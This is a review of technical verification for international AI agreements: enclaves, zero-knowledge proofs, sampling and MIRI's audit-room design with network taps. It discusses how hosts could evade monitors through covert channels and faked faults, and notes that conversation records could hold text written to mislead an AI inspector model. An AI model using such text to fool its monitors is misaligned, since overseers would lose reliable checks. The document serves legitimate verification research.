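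Baker and colleagues took their 2025 framework from the IAEA and adapted it. An inspector must confirm four things:

- The host produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims.
- Those models, data and code have the required properties.
- Declared activities account for all the work in known data centres.
- The host has no large hidden data centres.

This is another wider lesson, drawn from nuclear material accounting. The barrier idea applies to the equipment. Both sides vet the devices that collect data, and the data is analysed in confidence on small computer clusters that both can physically guard. A barrier cannot help with the fourth point, just as a lamp at Los Alamos gave no information about plutonium stored elsewhere. Baker and colleagues turn to intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff for that. They expect that a determined host could get around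 the technical measures until research makes substantial progress.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a second large study in 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They argue that better ways to verify missiles expanded the range of possible treaties late in the Cold War. Their proposal closest to an information barrier is a "mutually verified data center", where both sides could run tests on private data. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons even then.

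In his 2026 article, Harack contrasts such computing with older methods in which people examined sensitive data, such as inspections of nuclear weapons systems. This overstates the difference, because AVNG also hid sensitive data from its observers, showing them only lights in secure mode.

### Secure enclaves and the chip's maker

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs known code on data which outsiders cannot read. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which code it is running. A check of a model's risk score could work as follows:

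1. Host and inspector examine the test program and agree on its hash.
2. The host loads the program into the enclave, and the processor calculates the hash of what it has loaded.
3. The processor signs this hash with a key that goes back to the chip's maker. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with the agreed one.
4. The host supplies the encrypted weights. The program decrypts them inside the enclave, compares them with a hash that the host published earlier, and runs the test.
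5. The enclave releases only a signed pass or fail.

The comparison in the fourth step prevents the host from submitting a weaker model for the test. Proving that customers are using the same model requires a separate check on the chips that serve them.

Enclaves are fast, and the AI industry already uses them. Harack describes a demonstration by OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without revealing the data to each other. Hiding each side's data from the other matters more for AI than it did for plutonium. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a host that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

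The third step is the weak point, because the signature is only as reliable as the chip and the company that made it. Suppose the United States and China both used Nvidia chips. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would have to trust a signature that traces back to an American company, even though the American government might have forced that company to help it cheat. A Chinese host would have to trust the same company not to have left a way into the enclave. At Los Alamos the host had built the electronics, so only the inspector had reason to suspect the manufacturer. Neither side could resolve its doubts by examining a modern chip, because of the same problems warhead inspectors already face.

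Baker and colleagues therefore list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach. According to *OVIG* (2026), the guarantees also depend on the chip's design, which must isolate the enclave properly and not leak information through side channels such as timing or power use. Harack considers current enclaves good enough for commercial models but would not rely on them against the United States or China, and MIRI has similar doubts about existing AI chips.

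Harack's remedy is to move the sensitive step to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The host's own chips would record only hashes during normal work. Later the host would bring the original data to the neutral site, where computers would check them against the hashes, run the tests and release the results. The two sides could then concentrate on guarding one site. But a breach there could expose the host's real secrets, including the model weights.

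Some questions are too open-ended for a fixed test program. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a language model inside an enclave reads the host's code or documents and answers the inspector's questions about them. An inspector with unlimited questions could reconstruct the material, much as an inspector who could change the mass threshold could find the mass of plutonium. The design therefore limits the number of questions and the total information in the answers. In one version, the language model runs at an outside provider, which the host has to trust because it sees some of the data.

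### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspector no longer has to trust the host's chips to report a calculation correctly. The host publishes a commitment to the weights, similar to a hash, and then proves that a model with exactly those weights produced a given result. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main techniques. Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol checks a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12. In each round the inspector sends a random number and the host answers with a simple polynomial, which the inspector checks. A host that claims a false total will almost certainly fail these checks. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the host proves that every pair of input and output appears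 in an agreed table.

The inspector can check a proof in seconds or less, but producing one takes a lot of computation. AI chips work fast because they use short, rounded numbers, while proofs use exact arithmetic, sometimes with numbers 256 bits long. A proof must also cover every intermediate value in the calculation.

Proving how a model was used has become much faster. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or word fragments. In November 2026 Xia and colleagues listed a system called Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 on one Nvidia H100 chip. That is about 20 times as fast per token for a larger model, although the hardware and security settings differ. Proving training is still much slower. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, the system VeriLoRA takes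 two to four minutes to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

A host can also prove how a finished model scores on a test without proving how it was trained. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the inspector fixes a scoring rule and an acceptable range, and the host commits to the weights. The inspector chooses the test texts only after that, so the host cannot adjust the model to them. The host then runs the model on the texts and proves its score. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

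This comes close to a check against a danger threshold, but it reveals more than a lamp would. The inspector learns the score and must know the model's architecture. The host sees the test texts, so the inspector cannot use secret questions about weapons. Tests that rely on an outside source, such as a human judge or a laboratory experiment, pose another problem. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that, in a standard cryptographic model, zero-knowledge proofs cannot cover every computation that consults such a source. They can cover these computations if the source signs each answer, so a panel of judges would have to sign its verdicts.

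Proving a whole training run is the most ambitious goal. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a design in June 2026. They cite an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, which would turn a $100 million run into a $50 trillion one. They avoid most of this cost by proving only random samples:

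1. Before training, the host publishes a combined hash of the model's design, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. During training, the chips publish hashes of intermediate results at every step, and a separate device hashes the traffic between computers.
3. The inspector picks a step and some random entries in its results.
4. The host repeats that step from stored weights and proves that the chosen entries agree with the published hashes and the declared calculation.

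If 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random samples miss all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The design enforces a compute limit with a running total. Each proof adds the operations of the latest step and checks that

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t) ≤ F_max.

With a limit of 4 × 10²⁵ operations and steps of 4 × 10¹⁹ operations each, the host could prove at most a million steps. The proposed version makes the running total public, so the inspector could also follow the run's progress. The designers could close this leak by having the host prove that the total is below the limit without revealing the total.

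Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2–10 percent to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips repeat calculations bit for bit. The estimate covers only the first stage of training, for models that use all their weights at every step. It leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time. Leading developers increasingly rely on both. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems.

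The proof also cannot show that the published hashes describe work that took place, because a host could invent a consistent set of records. The design therefore needs the device on the network. In the stronger version of the design, the inspector owns that device, so the host has to make sure it leaks nothing. The proof removes much of the need to trust AI chips, but both sides still have to agree on monitoring hardware. MIRI treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "plan B" for when they mature, and prefers isolated computers for now.

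### What a correct answer can still reveal

Enclaves and proofs restrict what leaves the host's computers, but Daley, writing in August 2026, worries about what a rival could infer from the little that does leave. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a compute threshold. Each report might contain very little, but a series of them could show how often a laboratory conducts major experiments. Combined with satellite images and data on power use, hiring and chip deliveries, the reports might also reveal when a new model is due. A rival could store the reports and reanalyse them years later with better AI.

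Daley argues that better monitoring could therefore make agreement harder. A host that fears such inferences will release less information, which leaves the inspector less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then demand stricter checks, which increase the host's fear of spying. Daley illustrates the underlying conflict with the 1963 test-ban negotiations, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without intrusion.

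Even a strict limit on leaked information might not reassure the host. Reinhardt and colleagues proposed measuring a barrier's leakage in bits, but *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) shows that a few bits can do great harm if an adversary chooses which fact they convey. For example, one bit that reveals whether a data centre has just switched to military work could matter more than thousands of bits about its cooling system. *FlashProve-Next* addresses less obvious leaks by requiring that a proof's size, its arrival time and any failure to produce one not depend on the host's secrets.

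Daley's answer is a requirement he calls "filterability". The system must separate the evidence of compliance from the secret, and the host must be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. An information barrier does this for a single measurement, but Daley's requirement also includes tests of what an inspector could learn from repeated queries and from combining the answers with other data. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but notes that it does not show that filterability can be achieved for a whole agreement against a hostile state. He also accepts that no such system can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

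Daley's argument is more convincing about the leaks than about the vicious circle. The 1963 talks show that fear of spying can limit inspections, but not that better instruments make agreement less likely. Another of his examples suggests the opposite: an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later built some of its ideas into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants similar joint tests for AI, in much shorter cycles and starting before governments have fixed their positions. Axios reported that in September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents.

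## An audit room inside the data centre: the 2026 design by Naci Cankaya

Naci Cankaya's 2026 working paper for MIRI borrows more directly from nuclear information barriers than any other AI proposal. It cites CIVET and TRIS as precedents for computers that examine secret evidence and release only a verdict. Cankaya would put such computers in an audit environment, a sealed room on the host's site, so that confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

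MIRI assumes that the host and the inspector are both states with some of the best hackers in the world, each working with all its domestic companies. It also assumes that the host wants to break the rules and the inspector wants to steal model weights and customer data, but that neither wants to be seen cheating. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call such a party a covert adversary. It has no incentive to cheat once the probability of detection times the harm from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. The system therefore does not have to prevent every violation if it is likely to detect cheating.

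### One request, from question to verdict

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a companion paper by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), describes the equipment that records the traffic. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question and receives an answer of 120 tokens.

1. The question enters the cluster over a monitored fibre link, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap copies both, along with all other traffic on the link.
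2. The tap calculates a hash for each group of packets, without knowing where one answer ends and the next begins. If a group has 150 packets and each packet carries one token, the first hash covers the whole answer and the first 30 tokens of someone else's.
3. The hashes go to the inspector, outside the site. The host gets an identical copy, recalculates the hashes and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
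4. The host stores the traffic and keeps a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which questions and answers.
5. Later, perhaps months later, the inspector picks hashes at random and sends the choice into the audit environment over a one-way link.
6. The host supplies the matching packets, the manifest entries and whatever the computers need to repeat the work, including the model weights.
7. Separately sourced computers check that the packets produce the stored hash. They run the model on the question again, compare the result with the recorded answer, and screen the work for violations.
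8. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves the room, with a copy to each side.

If every check passes, the verdict can be as short as the list of hashes checked. If the host cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the replay gives a different answer, the two sides investigate. If the computers' results don't match each other, nothing leaves the room, and the mismatch starts an investigation.

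The host has to store the chips' answers, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate would fill at most 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 chips. Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre.

The recommended audit environment has at least three small clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Their hardware and software should have as little in common as possible, so that one flaw does not affect all of them. An inspector may not have trustworthy chips fast enough to run a large model. MIRI therefore suggests pairing a small, simple computer that the inspector trusts with fast AI chips that the inspector does not trust. The simple computer passes the question to the fast chips but withholds the recorded answer, so a rigged chip cannot copy it.

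### Glass instead of a trusted chip

Cankaya does not try to design a chip that both sides trust. According to MIRI, nuclear researchers tried for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Other researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the impurities in its silicon. The change adds no components, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it.

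Instead, each side brings electronics it trusts, and the two sides jointly inspect only the parts that direct the data. The most important of these is the optical splitter. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres with their cores fused together, so that light entering one leaves through both. It has no logic or memory in which to hide anything. Both sides can examine splitters under a microscope, or remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

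A splitter gives the host a copy of every bit that the inspector's tap sends. But a tap built to leak information could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the light. The host therefore adds a device that converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and sends it on with new timing. The inspector has no reason to trust this device, so a second splitter returns a copy of the device's output to the tap, which checks that the hashes are unchanged.

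The host could also try to smuggle results out past the tap, for example in the parts of a packet that carry addresses and serial numbers. Cankaya and colleagues would overwrite these with random values. If one side chose the values alone, it could use them to send messages, so each side contributes a number. If the host commits to 0110 and the inspector to 1010, the device writes a 1 wherever the two differ, which gives 1100. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number.

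Even a hash can reveal the tokens it covers if there are too few of them. If one hash covered a single token, an inspector could hash every token in the model's vocabulary and find the match. In a month, an inspector with a fast specialised chip could recover likely sequences of up to about seven tokens. Cankaya and colleagues recommend covering at least ten tokens with each hash, or hashing many packets together.

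Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that people could physically inspect a tap's logic if the tap only collected evidence and left the difficult checks to other computers. The risk then moves to those computers. At Los Alamos, the host's electronics handled the secret, and the inspector could not be sure of the answer. Here the inspector's own computer repeats the work, which makes authentication much easier. But that computer also handles the model weights and customers' messages, which makes certification harder. MIRI accepts a slow leak from the main cluster because the results of useful hidden work would take too long to send, but in the audit room even a few leaked bits could matter. However, the room might hold only three racks, so the two sides could guard it far more closely than a whole data centre.

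### How many checks are enough

If a share *p* of the records breaks the rules and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one violation is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 300 checks, the inspector has a 95.1 percent chance of catching a violation if the violation rate is 1 percent, but only a 25.9 percent chance if the rate is 0.1 percent. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, those rates correspond to the work of 1,000 chips and 100 chips. At the lower rate, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of catching a violation.

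*If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the design, gives the rule of thumb that after *n* checks without a failure, the inspector can be 95 percent sure that violations make up less than 3/*n* of the traffic. Checks accumulate, so at 300 a day the inspector reaches 3,000 in ten days, enough to catch a host that cheats steadily on 0.1 percent of the traffic.

The size of the cluster does not appear in the formula, so large sites need no more checks than small ones to limit the *share* of forbidden work. They do need more checks to limit the *amount*. In a cluster of a million chips, 0.1 percent is the work of 1,000 chips, and catching the work of 100 chips takes about 30,000 checks. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in a year, nearly a third of the 4 × 10²⁵ limit used as an example for zero-knowledge proofs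 of training. MIRI leaves open how much hidden work would be dangerous.

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every bad sample. If the screening misses half of them, detecting bad samples at a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 6,000 checks instead of 3,000. Sampling also works only if the forbidden work left a record. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps on the outside links stop the export of hidden work's results but do not directly stop the work itself. To find hidden work whose results stay inside, an inspector would have to compare the cluster's capacity with the work that the records explain.

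Sampling also helps with zero-knowledge proofs, the slower alternative. MIRI calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce these proofs for about 11,000 requests a day to a 13-billion-parameter model.

### Repeating a calculation exactly

Replay is most useful when it reproduces an answer down to the last bit. This is hard because AI chips round their results, and the order of the steps affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when added from left to right, because each 4 is rounded away. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. The order on a real chip depends partly on how many requests it handles at once, and a tiny difference can change the next token.

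If an inspector tolerates such differences, the host can hide data in its choice of answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token, and it is by far the largest they expect to remain. At that rate, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

The answer is to record the conditions of the original calculation: the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, the division of work between chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that when these conditions are matched, two widely used programs for running models give repeatable results without slower settings, except in operations whose order depends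 on which part of the chip finishes first. Cankaya also used software to reproduce results from several kinds of Nvidia chip, bit for bit, without the same hardware.

That emulator handled a small model, Qwen3 4B, and Cankaya had not optimised it for speed. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) independently reproduced Nvidia chips' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor with no loss of precision. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that gives repeatable results for one of its large commercial models. Exact replay therefore looks realistic for a model answering requests, although data centres change their software often and would have to retest replay each time.

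*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design in which the inspector measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output token, rather than requiring an exact match. The better the prediction, the less room the host has to hide results in the output.

### Training and purpose

A request is short and self-contained, but a training run may occupy a whole cluster for months, with its chips constantly exchanging large amounts of data over fast internal links. MIRI suggests either treating the entire cluster as one monitored unit or tapping the internal links, probably only in random samples. Replaying training also takes more computation. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, an audit could mean rerunning the training from its last saved checkpoint on the whole data centre. A speculative alternative is to train in separate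 groups of machines that rarely exchange results, so that the inspector could replay one group. *Hawkeye* covers the arithmetic of training, but not the problem of rerunning work on that scale. For now, the design is mainly a way to check how hosts use finished models.

An inspector can check whether a model is on an approved list just by comparing hashes, but needs judgement to decide whether someone used it for fraud or a covert influence campaign. MIRI considers this kind of case, where an approved model is put to a forbidden use, the hardest. Cankaya would have language models read the records inside the audit environment. Hausenloy and Li have built an inspector of this kind from Anthropic's model Claude. In their demonstration, it used readings such as power and temperature to tell training from answering requests and to classify models by size. Judging the purpose of a conversation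 is much more difficult, and the conversation may contain text written to mislead the inspecting model. Cankaya replies that the host keeps the old records, so the inspector can have them screened again with better software, and a cheater would have to fool those future programs too.

### False alarms and single bits

Inspectors cannot tell from a failed check alone whether the host cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the screening software misjudged an unusual case. If they excuse every failure, cheaters can pass off violations as faults, but if they treat every failure as a violation, they will soon wreck the agreement. MIRI wants joint tests beforehand to learn what honest faults look like, and a procedure for investigating failures step by step until the two sides can agree whether the cause was error or malice. The working paper does not specify the procedure.

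This gap weakens the argument that one detection is enough. Suppose one honest record in a thousand fails its check. With 3,000 checks a day, an honest host has about three failures, and a host cheating at a rate of 0.1 percent has about six. One day's results would not be enough to tell them apart reliably. Over a month the totals would be about 90 and 180, which is a clear difference only if both sides know the normal failure rate and it stays steady. Comparing hashes should produce very few false alarms. Judging the purpose of a conversation will produce many more, so the sampling formula is least reliable for the hardest cases.

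The inspector's computer can also leak information by deliberately giving a wrong verdict. The other computers then disagree and no verdict leaves the room, but the inspector notices that it is missing. MIRI counts this as one leaked bit per event and proposes an agreed limit on faults. Such a limit could allow too much leakage, because if the inspector can see which of 3,000 checks failed, a single fault conveys up to log₂ 3,000, or about 11.6 bits. Releasing one combined verdict a day would reduce this to one bit, but would also make accidental faults harder to trace.

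The host can also leak data by faking hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 real failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips. They estimate that faking failures at that rate could leak roughly a kilobit a day, which is far too little to export a model.

The design by Cankaya and colleagues does not cover data centres that the host never declared. At a declared site, it works only if data has no way out except the monitored links. Guards would have to watch the building, and sensors would have to detect radio and sound signals. MIRI considers it much more achievable to keep hidden channels below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them.

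### What people have built

Some parts of the system have early prototypes, but nobody has built the complete system. The working paper is a draft and includes a request for readers to find its mistakes.

| Part | Built or tested | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that cleans and hashes traffic | Simulation in Python at about 39 megabits a second | Hardware for links of 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as fast |
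| Removal of hidden signals from packets | A reprogrammed network switch at Rice University | A version with fixed circuits and no software |
| Exact replay | Software emulation of a small model | Speed, and whole training runs |
| AI inspector | Demonstration on readings such as power and temperature | Tests against deliberate deception |
| Audit environment | Nothing: a design on paper | A prototype, and secure ways to install and power it |

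Cankaya and colleagues expect the parts for a small demonstration to cost less than the engineers' time, because splitters, taps and hashing hardware are already on sale. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) supports some of this optimism. It proposes strictly partitioned data centres with one-way links, and concludes that companies could build them today with proven technology. But RAND aims to keep foreign spies away from the models, whereas Cankaya's audit environment gives the foreign state a computer in the room.

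Memory wiping, which MIRI treats as an optional extra, is more developed than most of the other parts. It is meant to remove anything the host has not declared, such as a half-trained model. The host fills the machine's memory with data calculated from a number the inspector supplies. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time for each reply. A host that has kept something else in memory must recalculate the missing data, and cannot do so in time.

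The engineering company Amodo Design first tried this on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, according to samdorey in *Memory Wipes*. The program overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory and an attached disk. The team then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Within a time limit of one millisecond, the server's processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes, fewer than the minimum of 65,536 needed to recover one missing entry.

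From these measurements, samdorey estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks, but about 24 hours with them. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged only about 160 when the team filled it. The team has not wiped a GB200, and it corrected its first published timings because they left out part of a security requirement.
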